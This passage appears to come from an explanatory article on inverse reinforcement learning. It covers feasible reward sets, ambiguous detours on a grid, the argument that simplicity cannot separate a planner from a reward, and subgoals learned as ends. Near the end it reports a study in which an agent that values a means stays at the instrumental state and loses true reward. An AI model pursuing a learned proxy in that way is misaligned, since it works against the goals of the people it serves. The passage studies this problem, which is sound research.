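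Another approach is to keep the *feasible set*, which contains every reward that fits the demonstrations. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines this set for perfect experts and for experts whose total reward falls short of the best possible by a known amount. Allowing a larger shortfall admits more rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on its shortfall, and keeps only the rewards that fit them all. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

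This too assumes that everyone has the same true reward. In the crossing, a reward only at C fits the first three moves, but the next three lead away from C. Requiring one reward to fit both segments would rule out the reward at C unless the permitted shortfall was large, but would never rule out a constant reward. This requirement brings back the single-reward assumption. With local rewards, each segment has its own feasible set, and adding a segment doesn't shrink the others.

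### Two readings of a detour

Suppose someone on the nine-cell grid walks from G to I by the route G, D, E, F, I, although G, H, I is two moves shorter. Perhaps they wanted only to reach I and were careless, in which case the one mistake was going up from G. Or perhaps they were careful and wanted to visit F first. With a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the Boltzmann policy gives the four moves these probabilities:

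| Reading | Probability of the four moves |
|---|---|
| Heading for I, careless (β = 1) | 0.0042 |
| Heading for I, careful (β = 5) | 0.0001 |
| Heading for F and then I, careful (β = 5) | 0.45 |

The two-goal reading fits about 107 times better than the careless one, but it also needs a second subgoal and a switch. If all nine cells are equally likely subgoals and each intention persists with probability 0.9, the second subgoal and the switch each make this reading nine times less probable before we see the demonstration, or 81 times together. The final odds are only 1.3 to 1 in its favour. If we had initially thought carelessness twice as likely as care, the odds would favour the careless reading.

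Repetition helps rule out random slips. Each further trip along the same route multiplies the odds in favour of two goals by about 12. But repetition does not rule out a consistent mistake. Someone who wrongly believes H is blocked will take this detour every time, and each move is the best one for reaching I given that belief.

Habit could also explain why a demonstrator goes through F. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models people as choosing among ready-made sequences of actions that work well enough but may not be optimal. A familiar route through F could be one of them.

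More recordings of the same walk would not show whether the walker wants to visit F, goes there out of habit, or goes there because they wrongly believe H is closed. Showing the walker that H is open would test the last explanation, but a walker acting out of habit might still go to F. The recorded turns of Michini's remote-controlled car were similarly ambiguous.

### Goals and planning errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise this problem. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's biases. Without limits on the planner, every reward is compatible with every policy, since the planner could be a rule that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

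One might hope that the simplest pair of planner and reward is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and construct three absurd pairs that are close to the minimum:

- a planner that always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action the person actually takes;
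- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each action the person actually takes.

The middle pair is much like the log-probability reward, since both turn the behaviour into the reward. Reversing both parts of any sensible pair also leaves the behaviour unchanged. For example, the walker on the detour might hate F and I but be extremely bad at avoiding them.

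The proof shows that the absurd pairs are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be noticeably more complex. They do not prove this, but they argue for it by pointing out that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what counts as a bias.

One reply is that those biases also make the behaviour complex, so the sensible pair could still be the simplest way to generate it. The argument may also count against relying on simplicity in physics, where simplicity seems to be a useful guide. One could divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in equally absurd ways, for instance by putting the whole history into the laws.

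This reply weakens the case against simplicity, but it doesn't rule out the reversed pair, which is about as simple as the original. Even a small difference in simplicity could matter, because a typical simplicity prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit. If reversing the pair took ten extra bits, the prior would make it 1,024 times less probable than the original. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and the behaviour doesn't determine which language to use.

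Better prediction would not settle the question either, because all these pairs predict the same actions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a later post defending the argument, adds that we attribute preferences to people because we want to satisfy those preferences, not to predict what people will do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that an AI system could infer preferences that let it outperform people only if it knew how they are biased, and that learning this seems very hard even with unlimited data.

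Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about which rewards and planners are reasonable. Methods for local rewards already do this by assuming Boltzmann choices, persistent intentions or positive rewards at subgoals. Their results can therefore still be meaningful under the theorem, but their assumptions need support from evidence outside the demonstrations. This evidence is more important with segmentation, because a method can fit a consistent planning error by adding a subgoal, whereas the same error would make a single reward fit badly.

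### Means and ends

Even a correctly inferred subgoal may matter to the expert only because of what it leads to. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An IRL system might infer that being vaccinated is rewarding, although she wants only to avoid the flu. The paper divides the value of an outcome into its value in itself and the difference it makes to other outcomes. If the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4% and avoiding the flu is worth 50, being vaccinated is worth 0.06 × 50 = 3, even if it has no value in itself. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

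This is closely related to the freedom in the reward formula. Choosing different values v can shift reward between an outcome and the steps that lead to it without changing the policy. Where the reward is placed matters once the environment changes. For example, if someone always fetches a key from a drawer before opening a door, a robot that has learned the drawer as a subgoal will still go there after a keypad replaces the lock.

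*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that rewarding a means can be harmful even when the means is still useful. In its example, an agent waits in a common state, passes through an instrumental state with a reward of −1, reaches a terminal state with a large reward, and returns to the common state. If the terminal reward is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step, this cycle yields an average reward of about 0.97 per step.

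Suppose the agent learns a reward of 5 for the instrumental state instead of the true reward of −1. Under the learned reward, staying there earns 5 per step, while completing the cycle earns only about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and receives a true reward of −1 at every step.

A positive reward at a waypoint carries the same risk, but a stopping rule reduces it. In Michini's options and windowed SWIRL, the robot moves on to the next subgoal once it reaches the current one, so it can't keep collecting the same reward. The rule doesn't help if the waypoint is no longer useful, because the robot still goes there first.

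Learning a person's subgoals is enough for some purposes. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes learning what a person wants in the very long term from learning the narrower subgoals they are pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment. An assistant can help schedule the appointment without knowing why it matters, as long as the appointment remains useful.

Researchers can test whether an expert values a waypoint for its own sake by making it unnecessary and seeing whether the expert still goes there. Switching SWIRL placed the mice's "home" reward at the labyrinth's central junction, which every route out of the maze passes through. If researchers opened a shortcut from the water port to the cage, a mouse that wanted only to go home should stop visiting the junction on the way. The existing recordings all come from the maze without a shortcut, so they cannot be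 used to determine whether the mice value the junction itself.
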